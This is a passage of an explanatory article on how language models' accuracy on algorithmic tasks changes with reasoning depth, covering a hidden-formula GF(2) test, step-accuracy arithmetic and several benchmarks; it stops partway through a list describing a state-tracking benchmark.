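# How language models generalise to algorithmic tasks deeper than their training: brittle extrapolation, stable reasoning and the effect of tools

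## What does it mean for a language model to reason beyond its training?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It can produce sentences, proofs or working software by adding each predicted token to the text and predicting again. The model learns to make these predictions rather than following rules written by a programmer. It is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which each prediction can draw on the most relevant earlier parts of the text.

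According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples from across the internet and then refine it. One refinement method, reinforcement learning, rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. A model's training examples, with their subjects, lengths and levels of difficulty, make up its training distribution. A question unlike anything in that distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD).

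A model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text the model reads before its next prediction, so the chain also records the work so far. Reasoning models are language models trained to write such chains, often long ones, which takes more computation per question. Many systems also let the model use tools. It calls an outside program, most often an interpreter that runs code the model has written, and receives the result as text. Here, an unaided model is one that uses no tools, though it may write a chain of thought.

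Few researchers now doubt that language models can produce something new. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) cite reported solutions of open problems as a sign that reasoning models have some capacity to go beyond their training. One such report is OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Koplow and colleagues ask whether that capacity stays reliable as problems grow. A person who can add three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit numbers, though slowly, because the rule is the same. It is harder to tell whether a language model has learned the rule or only what the rule produces at familiar sizes.

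### Longer, deeper or newly combined

Suppose Ana holds an apple, Ben a banana and Cleo a coin. Ana and Ben swap what they hold, and then Ben and Cleo swap, so the apple goes to Ben and then to Cleo. A task's depth is the number of dependent steps it requires. This puzzle has a depth of two, because working out what the second swap does to the apple requires the result of the first. Keeping an exact record of a changing situation is called state tracking. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of puzzle, which it calls HandSwap. Many practical problems have the same underlying structure. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that a result from 1986 reduces a wide range of tasks, including evaluating logical expressions, to tracking rearrangements of five or more objects.

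Suppose a model has trained only on short stories with at most four swaps. A new story can go beyond that training in three ways. It can add two pages of irrelevant description to the same two swaps, which makes the input longer but leaves the work unchanged. It can contain forty swaps, which makes the task deeper. Or it can combine steps that the model has seen only separately. For example, the training stories might include Ana swapping with Ben and Ben swapping with Cleo, but never one straight after the other. A story that combines them is new even though it is as short and shallow as the ones in training.

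In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) distinguish a problem's depth, the number of steps between question and answer, from its length. A long row of identical letters can be trivial to process, while a three-line logic puzzle can require a long deduction. Older work calls success on longer sequences "productivity" and success on new combinations of known parts "systematicity", but neither term covers success on problems that need more steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also defines generalisation in depth separately, as solving problems that require longer chains of operations than those in training. The common term "length generalisation" is looser, since it covers both longer inputs and longer reasoning traces.

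In practice the three are hard to separate. Forty swaps usually take forty sentences to describe, so a deeper story is also a longer one. Writing "repeat the two swaps twenty times" would shorten the story, but it also allows a shortcut. Three repetitions return every item to its original owner, so twenty repetitions have the same effect as two, and a puzzle that seems to need forty steps needs only four. Depth therefore has to mean the number of steps a task requires, not the number it mentions.

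A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers without carrying out the intended computation. The shortcut above is mathematically sound and works for any number of repetitions, but others work only on the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a small example in which a model must accept strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Its training covers every string of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A model that has memorised those two strings classifies all its training data correctly but wrongly rejects 000111.

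An experimenter can separate depth from other sources of difficulty. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) varies the number of objects and the number of swaps independently, and makes the model gemma-4-26b answer without a chain of thought. The model located the moved object every time after one swap and in 88 to 94% of cases after two, but in only 40 to 75% after three or four. It could still report the last swap in every case, and when the prompt supplied the current arrangement, it answered correctly 83 to 100% of the time. So the model could read the story and mostly use the arrangement once it had it, but it often failed to update the arrangement over three or four swaps. This shows that accuracy depends on depth, which is a weaker finding than failure beyond training, because four swaps were probably within gemma's training.

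### Why researchers use algorithmic tasks

Swap puzzles, long multiplication and logical deduction are algorithmic tasks, meaning that a definite procedure leads from the question to the answer. They are convenient tests because a few lines of code can compute the right answer, so nobody has to judge the responses. Experimenters can also choose the depth and generate as many new instances as they need. For example, five people can form ten different pairs, so there are 10^20 possible sequences of twenty swaps, far more than any training set could hold.

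Fresh instances matter because published test questions leak into models' training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this contamination among the reasons why many common tests give limited insight into real performance. In *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) therefore generate every question at the time of the test. They also keep the background knowledge needed to a minimum, so that missing knowledge is not mistaken for poor reasoning, and hold input length roughly steady as the task gets harder.

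How confidently researchers can tell whether a question lies outside the training distribution depends on the model. If they train a small model from scratch, they have the complete training set and can check. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using strings of letters and two operations, one that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet and one that rotates the order of the letters. Their models scored 100% on combinations from training. After training on three of the four possible pairs of operations, they scored 0.01% on the fourth, rotation followed by rotation, even though rotation itself had appeared in training. They wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost never got the final answer right.

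Separate experiments changed only the length of the string. Models trained on four letters failed on three and on five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. However, three pairs of operations provide little evidence that operations combine freely, and the gap closed quickly once about 0.015% of the further training data was of the kind missing from the original training.

Yang and colleagues could also be certain what was new to their model. They trained a six-layer transformer to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by writing out its work, and capped the length of that work in training. The model gave the right final answer in 99.6% of cases when the work was just below the cap, 79.0% when it was between the cap and 1.25 times the cap, and 24.5% when it was between 1.25 and 1.5 times the cap.

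Outsiders cannot run this check on a commercial model because its training data are secret. Qi and colleagues instead ask each model for familiar kinds of example and treat those as a stand-in for its training data. Koplow and colleagues, who test whether a model can recover a hidden logical formula term by term, argue that formulas drawn at random from so large a space are "exceedingly unlikely" to have appeared in training. That argument is sound for individual instances but weaker for the type of task and its depth, since a developer could have trained on thousands of machine-made swap puzzles with a hundred swaps each without outsiders knowing. Success at depth fifty therefore may or may not show that a commercial model can reason beyond its training, but failure there is easier to interpret because it marks a limit whatever the training data contained.

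The claim that transformers rely on remembered fragments goes back to *Faith and Fate*, in which Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and an optimisation problem. The model was nearly perfect on problem sizes it had seen but failed on wider or deeper ones, even when its training examples showed the steps. For multiplication and the optimisation problem, the partial computations behind its correct answers had appeared in the training data far more often than those behind its wrong ones. The team concluded that the model was matching pieces of memorised computations instead of applying a procedure.

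That conclusion no longer holds for transformers in general. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained models with chain of thought on short or restricted chains and found that the models could carry out longer, unseen ones. It was crucial that the written steps explicitly tracked the current state.

### Small errors, long chains

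Even a model that has learned the right rule makes mistakes, and it is more likely to make one in a longer chain of steps. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes a chain of N steps correctly with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, this is about 61% for 50 steps and 13% for 200.

Solving the same formula for depth gives the horizon, the depth at which whole-chain accuracy falls below a chosen level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, where p is the step accuracy. For a level of 50%, a step accuracy of 0.9 gives a horizon of 7 steps, 0.99 gives 69 and 0.999 gives 693. When step accuracy is already close to 1, an improvement too small to notice on a single step therefore multiplies the length of task a model can finish.

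The formula assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, and real models can break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one by one. All but the smallest models were close to perfect on the first word. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% whole-chain accuracy within 15 turns, whereas a constant 99% per step would have left it at 86%. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

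A long chain can therefore fail for two reasons, and telling them apart requires a second quantity. Next-step accuracy, γ_g, is the probability that the model gets the next step right when given the g earlier steps, all correct. A model is stable if γ_g stays above some fixed positive level as g grows. It is brittle if γ_g is high at depths seen in training and falls towards chance beyond them. Experiments can only test finite depths, so a finding of stability applies only to the range tested.

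The following figures are calculated for three hypothetical models. Two are stable, with constant step accuracies of 0.99 and 0.999. The third is brittle, with a step accuracy of 0.999 for the first 40 steps and 0.5 after that.

| Steps in the chain | Stable, 0.99 | Stable, 0.999 | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | practically 0 |

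On chains of ten steps, the brittle model beats the first stable model and ties with the second, so a short test would rank them wrongly. At a thousand steps, the stable model with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 does about as badly as the brittle one. Because a stable model can fail most long chains, a fall in final-answer accuracy to zero doesn't prove that a model is brittle.

Liang and colleagues prove a related result for models that learn single steps and then chain them. If the states along the new chain resemble those from training, the error on the whole task is at most the sum of the step errors times a constant that does not grow with depth. In the worst case, the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a longer chain needs smaller step errors for the bound to guarantee an accurate result.

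Stability is still useful because small, constant errors can be repaired. If a checker can recognise a wrong step, the model can try again. It needs two independent attempts on average when its next-step accuracy is 0.5, but 220 when its accuracy is 1 in 220, which is no better than guessing in the main experiments of Koplow and colleagues. In their test, the frontier model Sol 5.6, working unaided, found the next term in 10 of 10 cases at depth 15 and in 3 of 100 at depth 127. The model was given every earlier term correctly, so earlier mistakes cannot explain the drop.

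## How can a test make depth the only thing that gets harder?

A fall in accuracy between depth 15 and depth 127 shows the effect of depth only if the deeper problems are not harder for some other reason, such as longer prompts or less familiar wording. A high score can also be misleading if the problems have a shorter route to the answer than their labelled depth suggests. Koplow and colleagues designed their hidden-formula test to remove as many of these explanations as they could.

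### Why ordinary problems have no single depth

Koplow and colleagues identify three obstacles to measuring step-by-step progress on ordinary problems. The level of abstraction is ambiguous, so one person may count as a single step what another counts as five. Solvers can break a problem into parts in several ways, so two correct solutions may have no step in common. And a problem may have too many solution paths to sample, in which case an experimenter cannot tell whether an unexpected step could still lead to the answer.

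Even in a simple chain of logic, a problem's depth depends on which rules of inference the solver may use, and nobody has a list of the rules a language model uses. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, consider a problem that gives a fact, a, and five rules: a implies b, b implies c, and so on up to f. Someone who applies one rule at a time must take all five steps to reach f. Someone who may also merge rules, going from "a implies b" and "b implies c" straight to "a implies c", has 42 minimal proofs, and no step appears in all of them. The paper also proves that adding valid rules of inference can make a necessary step avoidable but never the reverse.

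Juran and colleagues also audited published collections of logic problems, counting the steps that every possible proof must contain. In FLD×2, a collection of machine-made deductions, problems with a stated depth of five contained about two such steps on average. In ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, 71% of the individual answers they examined had no such steps, though for 46% of those answers the auditing program reached its limit before it had listed every proof. In ProofWriter, by contrast, 93% of the steps in the smallest proofs were unavoidable. The team also generated new problems, averaging 13 steps, in which every step was necessary under the stated rules.

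A long task can also involve a lot of work but little depth. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, studied tasks in which an AI agent types commands into a computer. They counted the operations each task needs separately from the times the agent must read a result before it can choose its next command. Of the machine-generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% required the agent to stop and read a result no more than three times. The rest of their length came from operations that the agent could write into one script.

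Even when a task really requires many steps, a correct final answer is weak evidence that a model went through them. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) varies the number of steps from 5 to 50 while keeping the type of task fixed, and 14.5% of correct answers came after incorrect intermediate reasoning. The evidence is even weaker for yes-or-no questions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but the summary of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

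Wording can matter more than structure. Juran and colleagues confirmed that two versions of Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, differ only in vocabulary. Older models had reached up to 62.6% accuracy on the ordinary version but under 5% on the renamed one.

A clean test of depth therefore needs exactly one correct next step at each point, which a solver can find only by using the earlier steps. The wording, the amount of new evidence and the number of possible answers should stay the same at every depth. Guessing should rarely succeed, and the experimenter should be able to check each step without judging the rest of the solution.

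### A hidden formula made of switches

The test uses GF(2), a number system that contains only 0 and 1. Multiplication works as usual, so a product of bits is 1 only if every bit is 1, which makes it the logical operation AND. Addition also works as usual, except that 1 + 1 = 0, which makes it the logical operation XOR, written ⊕. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so adding the same bit a second time cancels it.

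Each hidden formula has two kinds of input, payload bits (v1, v2 and so on) and address bits (a1, a2 and so on). Every term is the product of a few payload bits, M_j(v), multiplied by its own address bit, a_j. The formula is the XOR of all the terms:

f(a, v) = a1·M1(v) ⊕ a2·M2(v) ⊕ … ⊕ a_n·M_n(v)

An address bit works as a switch. If a1 is 0, the term a1·M1(v) is 0 whatever the payload. If a1 is 1, the term equals M1(v).

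In a trial at depth g, the prompt lists the first g terms, all correct, followed by 32 new rows. Each row contains one setting of the address and payload bits, labelled with the formula's value for that setting. The prompt also gives the address bit in the next term, and the model must name the payload bits in that term. A program accepts the answer only if it exactly matches the true set of payload bits.

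The program that generates the rows chooses the address bits carefully. It sets the next term's address bit to 1 and all later ones to 0, and it flips a fair coin for each of the g earlier ones. The later terms therefore disappear, the next term is always switched on, and about half of the known terms are on in any given row. What remains of the formula has two parts:

label = [a1·M1(v) ⊕ … ⊕ a_g·M_g(v)] ⊕ M_next(v)

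The part in square brackets is the mask, and M_next(v) is the signal. A solver that has the known terms can calculate the mask for each row and XOR it with the label. The mask then cancels, leaving a residual that is equal to the signal:

label ⊕ mask = signal

Galanti (2026), one of the test's designers, compares the known terms to a key in the plain-language account *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*. The key lets a solver decode the new rows, and without it the labels look almost random.

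### A small case by hand

Take four payload bits and terms that each use two of them, which gives six possible pairs. The known terms are a1·v1v2 and a2·v2v3. The third term's payload product is v1v4, but the solver does not know this. Here are two rows, with the third address bit set to 1 in both:

| a1, a2 | v1 v2 v3 v4 | Label | Mask | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 1 0 1 | 0 | v1v2 = 1 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 |
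| 0, 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | v2v3 = 0 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 |

A residual of 1 means both hidden payload bits are 1 in that row. The active bits are v1, v2 and v4 in payload 1101, and v1, v3 and v4 in payload 1011. Only v1 and v4 are active in both, so the next term must be a3·v1v4.

A solver that ignored the known terms and treated the labels as the signal would get the wrong answer. Payload 1101 has the label 0, so the solver would rule out every pair from v1, v2 and v4, including the right one. The label 1 for payload 1011 would then leave only v1v3 and v3v4, both wrong.

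However, a solver that forgot only a2·v2v3 would still answer correctly, because that term is switched on only for payload 1011, where v2v3 is 0. At such a small size, a correct answer does not show that the solver used all the information it had.

### Making the labels useless without the known terms

The main experiments use 12 payload bits and terms of total degree 4, each with one address bit and three payload bits. There are 220 ways to choose three of the 12 payload bits, so a random guess succeeds with probability 1/220, or about 0.45%, at every depth.

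The payloads need some care. If each payload bit were a fair coin flip, a product of three would be 1 only one time in eight. Most terms would then leave the label unchanged even when switched on, and the mask would be weak. Koplow and colleagues instead give every payload the same number of 1s, w, chosen so that a random product is 1 about half the time. For a payload with w ones, the probability is

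ρ = (ways to choose 3 bits from w) / (ways to choose 3 bits from 12)

This is 84/220 (0.38) with w = 9, 120/220 (0.55) with w = 10, and 165/220 (0.75) with w = 11. The value for w = 10 is closest to one half, so every payload has ten 1s and two 0s.

The strength of the mask follows from a short calculation. Consider a solver that has the rows but not the known terms, and a row in which m known terms are switched on. To this solver, each of those terms is an unknown bit that is 1 with probability ρ. Replace each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, so that XOR becomes ordinary multiplication. The average value of one bit is then (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ. Because the terms are independent, the average of their product is (1 − 2ρ)^m. This average is also the probability that the mask is 0 minus the probability that it is 1. The label matches the signal exactly when the mask is 0, so the probability of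 a match differs from one half by

½|1 − 2ρ|^m

In the main experiments, |1 − 2ρ| is 1/11. One active term reduces the solver's advantage over a coin flip to 4.5 percentage points, and two reduce it to 0.4. With 15 active terms, which is typical at depth 31, the advantage is about one part in 10^16. With coin-flip payloads, the advantage would still be about 0.7 percentage points, small, but able to add up over enough rows.

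### Four kinds of solver

Koplow and colleagues check that the test blocks shortcuts by comparing solvers with access to different information. A diligent solver has all the known terms and all the new rows. A history-only solver has just the known terms, a data-only solver has just the new rows, and a partial solver has some of each.

The history-only solver can do no better than guess, because the generating program draws each term's three payload bits independently of the others. Even if the solver remembers 127 earlier terms perfectly, all 220 possibilities for the next term are equally likely.

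The mask stops the data-only solver only when there are enough known terms. A fraction 1/2^g of rows have every known term switched off, so their label is the signal, and a solver can recognise these rows by their address bits. This fraction is large at the shallowest depths and negligible at greater ones. At depth 0 there is no mask, so the data-only solver has the same information as the diligent one.

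The same calculation applies to a solver that misses only some of the terms, whichever they are. If it misses one, that term is off in about 16 of the 32 rows, and those rows may be enough to find the answer. If it misses five, only one row on average has all five off. If it misses ten, there is usually no row with all ten off. A high score at large depth is therefore good evidence that a model used most of the known terms, but not proof that it used all of them.

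Koplow and colleagues ran all four solvers on 2,000 generated formulas at each depth. Only the diligent solver remained accurate at every depth. The other three could not solve the task from depth 31 onwards.

### Why 32 rows are enough at any depth

The prompt contains enough evidence to solve the problem at every depth, so a lack of evidence would not explain a fall in accuracy on deeper problems. Once a solver has removed the mask, it must work out which three of 12 payload bits produce the residuals, and this small puzzle is the same at depth 127 as at depth 0.

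The method from the hand-worked case, keeping only the bits that are active in every row with a residual of 1, still applies. A residual of 1 means that all three hidden bits are active, and about 17 of the 32 rows have this residual. In each of these rows, any one of the nine other payload bits is active with probability 7/9, so the chance that a particular wrong bit is active in all 17 is (7/9)^17, or about 1.4%. Because there are nine wrong bits and the number of rows with a residual of 1 varies, the method finds exactly the right three bits in about 86% of trials.

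A solver can do better by also using the rows whose residual is 0. It can test each of the 220 possible products against all 32 residuals, and in over 99% of trials only the correct product fits. Neither calculation involves g.

Koplow and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For terms of fixed size and reasonably balanced products, the number of rows needed grows with the logarithm of the number of payload bits and does not depend on depth. Their cautious bound requires 88 rows in the main setting to guarantee 95% success for the method of keeping shared bits. The prompt has 32 rows, which is too few for that guarantee but enough for a solver that uses all the residuals.

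### What still changes with depth

The design keeps the evidence and the number of possible answers constant while the computation grows. On average, half of the g known terms are on in each row, so a solver that uses all 32 rows must evaluate about 16g products of three bits. The averages below show how this work grows as the rows without a mask disappear.

| Known terms (g) | Rows with no mask, out of 32 | Products to evaluate |
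|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 112 |
| 15 | 0.001 | 240 |
| 31 | practically 0 | 496 |
| 127 | practically 0 | 2,032 |

Accuracy could fall between depths 3 and 15 because the model can no longer rely on rows without a mask, or because it has five times as many products to evaluate. Beyond depth 15 almost no rows without a mask remain, so a further fall is easier to attribute to the growing computation.

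Most of that growth is in what Huang and colleagues call work. The products in a row do not depend on one another, so a solver could compute them in any order, or all at once, before combining them. A model that writes out a running total creates a chain of dependent steps, but the task does not require a chain that long. The long dependent chain runs between trials, because finding term 128 depends on the 127 terms before it, but the prompt supplies those terms. The test therefore measures next-step accuracy given a long history that the model did not have to build.

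The prompt also gets longer, because it has to list every known term and each row needs at least one address bit per term. At depth 127, the address and payload bits in the 32 rows come to at least 4,480 digits. Length alone can reduce accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting irrelevant text between the information needed for a question and the question itself. With inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out the necessary information exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the added text was only blank space.

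Experimenters can separate depth from length by varying the depth of the question while keeping the input length fixed. In the original version of the test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, depth and length had a correlation of 0.97, and a statistical model attributed nearly all of the decline in accuracy to length. The team then wrote new problems in which questions of different depths shared the same rules and facts. With the input fixed at about 2,600 tokens, the average accuracy of four models fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. Length had an effect of similar size, since the same models scored 99.1% at depth 0 when the input was only 133 tokens long.

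*ProgramDistill* (2026) supports the same conclusion for software tasks that require several dependent repairs. The average score fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8, while the typical prompt slightly more than doubled in length. Scores also tended to fall with depth among runs with prompts of similar length.

The GF(2) test has no comparable control, though one would be easy to add. Every prompt could list 127 known terms, with the surplus terms switched off in all 32 rows, so that the prompt stayed the same length while the number of active terms varied. Without that control, next-step accuracy could fall because of the longer prompt, the larger computation or both.

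The proof that the mask works also has a gap, because the formula ½|1 − 2ρ|^m applies to one row at a time, but all 32 rows share the same unknown terms. Several labels together might therefore contain information that no single label does. Koplow and colleagues prove that every row in a batch is likely to have a strong mask at large depths, but this still treats the rows separately. They check for useful combinations only in simulations, which cannot rule out a better data-only method. An undiscovered shortcut could raise a model's score but would not explain a collapse, so the gap matters more for interpreting success than failure.

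Finally, a model that reconstructed a whole formula would have to rely on its own earlier answers, and one wrong answer would affect every later mask. Suppose one known term has the wrong three payload bits. That term is switched on in about 16 of the 32 rows at each later step. It would corrupt between 4 and 10 residuals on average, depending on how many bits the wrong product shares with the right one. An attentive solver might notice that none of the 220 products fits and go back to find the mistake, but the test does not allow this.

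## How does unaided accuracy change as tasks get deeper?

Unaided accuracy usually falls as tasks get deeper, but the depth at which it falls varies widely. Some small models have followed simple if-then chains through 128 steps without an error, while larger models have failed at other tasks within ten steps. On the hidden-formula test, every model that Koplow and colleagues ran without tools ended up with accuracy close to that of guessing.

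### The hidden-formula test

Koplow and colleagues began with four small models from Alibaba's Qwen3-2507 series, two with about 4 billion weights and two with about 30 billion. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers fairly directly, and a Thinking version, which writes a long chain of thought first. They generated 500 formulas at each of six depths from 0 to 31.

The smaller Instruct model did no better than guessing even at depth 0, where there is no mask to remove. The other three solved some shallow problems but became less accurate as depth increased. The larger Thinking model did much better than its Instruct counterpart at shallow depths, but its accuracy had also fallen close to chance by depth 31.

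The team then tested two far stronger models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with both set to high reasoning effort. These are their correct answers without tools:

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The samples at depth 15 are small. A score of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 78%, and 6 out of 10 with anything from about 30% to 85%, so Opus's accuracy may already have been falling at that depth. The team tested no depths between 15 and 127, so the results also don't show where the collapse begins or how sudden it is.

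At depth 127, both models were probably still slightly better than chance, because random guessing would produce three or more correct answers in 100 only about 1% of the time. At depth 255, their scores were in line with guessing.

Next-step accuracy can collapse even if each small operation stays equally reliable, because finding the next term takes more than eight times as much calculation at depth 127 as at depth 15. If a model evaluated every product of bits with the same accuracy at any depth, and needed all of them to be right, a success rate of 60% at depth 15 would fall to about 1% at depth 127, which is close to what Opus scored.

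Sol's results fit this explanation less well. A constant error rate that gives 3% accuracy at depth 127 implies about 66% at depth 15, where a model would then get 10 out of 10 only about 2% of the time. The assumption is also too strict, since a careful solver can tolerate a few mistakes in the 32 rows. Whatever the cause, next-step accuracy fell towards chance, so both models count as brittle on this task.

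### One model with three different limits

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* measures whole-chain accuracy instead, so the model has to carry out every step itself. It has three families of task:

- **Pointers:** seven variables hold different digits, and the model updates them through a series of shifts and additions.
- **Grid:** the model rotates a three-by-three grid, shifts its rows and swaps its corners.
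- **Alliances:** ten agents form alliances and rivalries one at a time. After each change, the model must work out which other relationships follow from it, and at the end it must give the relationship between two of the agents.

Each of five models attempted 40 problems per family at each of ten depths, from 5 updates to 50, which makes 6,000 attempts in all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score:

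| Updates | Pointers | Grid | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| 10 | 90% | 25% | 5% |
| 20 | 68% | 8% | 0% |
| 30 | 58% | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 55% | 10% | 5% |

Each figure comes from only 40 problems, so some of these percentages could be off by as much as 16 points, but the differences between the columns are much larger. On pointers, Claude's results are close to those of a model that gets each step right with a constant probability of 0.987, which would complete 52% of 50-step chains.

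A constant accuracy per step fits the other two columns poorly. For alliances, the benchmark's estimate of 0.863 predicts 48% at five updates and 23% at ten, but Claude scored much lower, at 35% and 5%. On the grid, the estimate of 0.929 predicts 48% at ten updates and 2.5% at fifty. Claude scored 25% and 10%, so its accuracy fell faster than predicted and then levelled off, perhaps partly because some of its correct answers were lucky.

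One reason for the early collapse on alliances is that a single update can require many steps. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change the relationships in many of them, with some changes depending on others. Five alliance updates may therefore require a much longer chain of deductions than five pointer updates. Yet at five updates, the models' responses averaged only about 130 tokens for alliances, compared with about 205 for pointers.

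At 15 updates, Claude solved none of 20 alliance problems, even when the prompt required it to restate every relationship after each update. Labelling each agent's position in the list raised the score to only four of 20.

All five models predate the 2026 frontier, and the benchmark includes no specialised reasoning models, so its absolute scores are out of date. The newest models rarely fail on short algorithmic tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on elementary problems such as sorting a list or editing a string. Each problem came in four versions, and a model passed only if it was right on four tries at every version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% by this measure on the mathematical and algorithmic problems. The test does not vary depth, so it does not show how deep a task the newest models can handle.

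### Where accuracy falls slowly

The easiest case is a chain of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", with random symbols and no irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports results for sixteen open-weight models. At 128 steps, all five models tuned mainly to follow instructions scored 100%. So did gpt-oss:20b, a reasoning model, although its score excludes two attempts that hit the length limit. One small reasoning model scored 70%.

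This task may be easier than its depth suggests. If every rule belongs to the same chain, a model may be able to identify the conclusion without following each link.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that requires some searching. The prompt lists randomly chosen pairs of equal variables, and the model must decide whether two other variables must therefore be equal. The depth is the smallest number of listed equalities needed to connect the two. With 144 variables, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 0.04% of the time at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7.

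The error rate stayed below 1% up to depth 7, but it roughly doubled with each additional step. If each step had carried the same small risk of error, a rate of 0.04% at depth 3 would have risen to only about 0.09% at depth 7. If the doubling continued, the error rate would reach about 6% at depth 10 and 50% at depth 13. These results don't show that it does continue, and deeper connections also tend to occur in more sparsely connected sets of variables, which may be harder for other reasons. Still, good results up to depth 7 are weak evidence that accuracy would remain stable at greater depths.

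Newer reasoning models did better. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of equalities in the prompt and recorded each model's highest error rate. With 144 variables, this was about 3.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1% for both GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-R1 erred most often when the connecting chains were longest, which suggests that depth was its main difficulty.

Models show a similar mix of strength and weakness on formal proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write, check and repair proofs that a program could verify. They kept the problems to a few pages so that a lack of space could not explain the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on a basic proof-writing task, but even the strongest models remained far from solving the tasks that required them to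 satisfy many constraints at once or to build a proof from very small steps.

When writing proofs, models also made logical errors that they correctly rejected when shown the same inference on its own.

### How far models get without writing steps down

All of these limits depend on whether the model can write out its work. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, comes in versions with and without a thinking mode. In the equal-variables test with 144 variables, its worst error rate was above 90% without thinking and about 1% with it.

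Without thinking, the model gave wrong answers about 4.4% of the time at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the model did worse than guessing at depths 2 and 3. The correct answer at all of these depths is "yes", because any two variables joined by a chain are equal. The model most likely answered "no" unless it found the two variables listed together, a shortcut that works at depth 1 and fails at every greater depth.

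Training a model specifically for the task only slightly increases the depth it can handle. In *SanSi* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B learned to answer swap puzzles with no intermediate text. Its training included puzzles in which the object changed hands up to eight times, but its accuracy stayed at 75% or more only up to three changes.

A second task used a chain of statements by people who may be lying. Four times as much training extended the limit from three steps to five, but the model still scored 51.5%, no better than chance, on problems deeper than those in training.

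*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that chooses an answer in one pass, on logs of changes to users' projects. Jev could find any single event, even in logs of 20,000 tokens, but its accuracy dropped when it had to combine just two changes to work out a user's current projects. With sixteen changes, its accuracy was between 53% and 80%. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 described an earlier state of the user's projects, so Jev was mostly leaving out the latest changes. This pattern resembles gemma-4-26b's difficulty with swap puzzles.

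The strongest models also depend on written reasoning, even for short problems. Kelly and colleagues compared Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low reasoning effort. Lowering the effort reduced its score on their strict measure from 97.5% to 55.1% on the mathematical and algorithmic problems, but by only about three points on problems about what an image shows. Extra writing therefore helps most when the answer requires several steps.

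Unaided accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model wrote before answering. A three-step limit for a model that answers immediately measures a different ability from a fifty-step limit for a model that writes out each step.

### What determines the breaking point besides depth

The clearest evidence comes from a test that keeps the length of a task roughly constant and changes how its steps depend on one another. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, in which a model reads a long list of changes to variables and gives their final values. Each problem has four versions, with the same number of variables and with changes in the same places:

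- Every change gives a variable the value it already had.
- Every change gives a variable a new, stated value.
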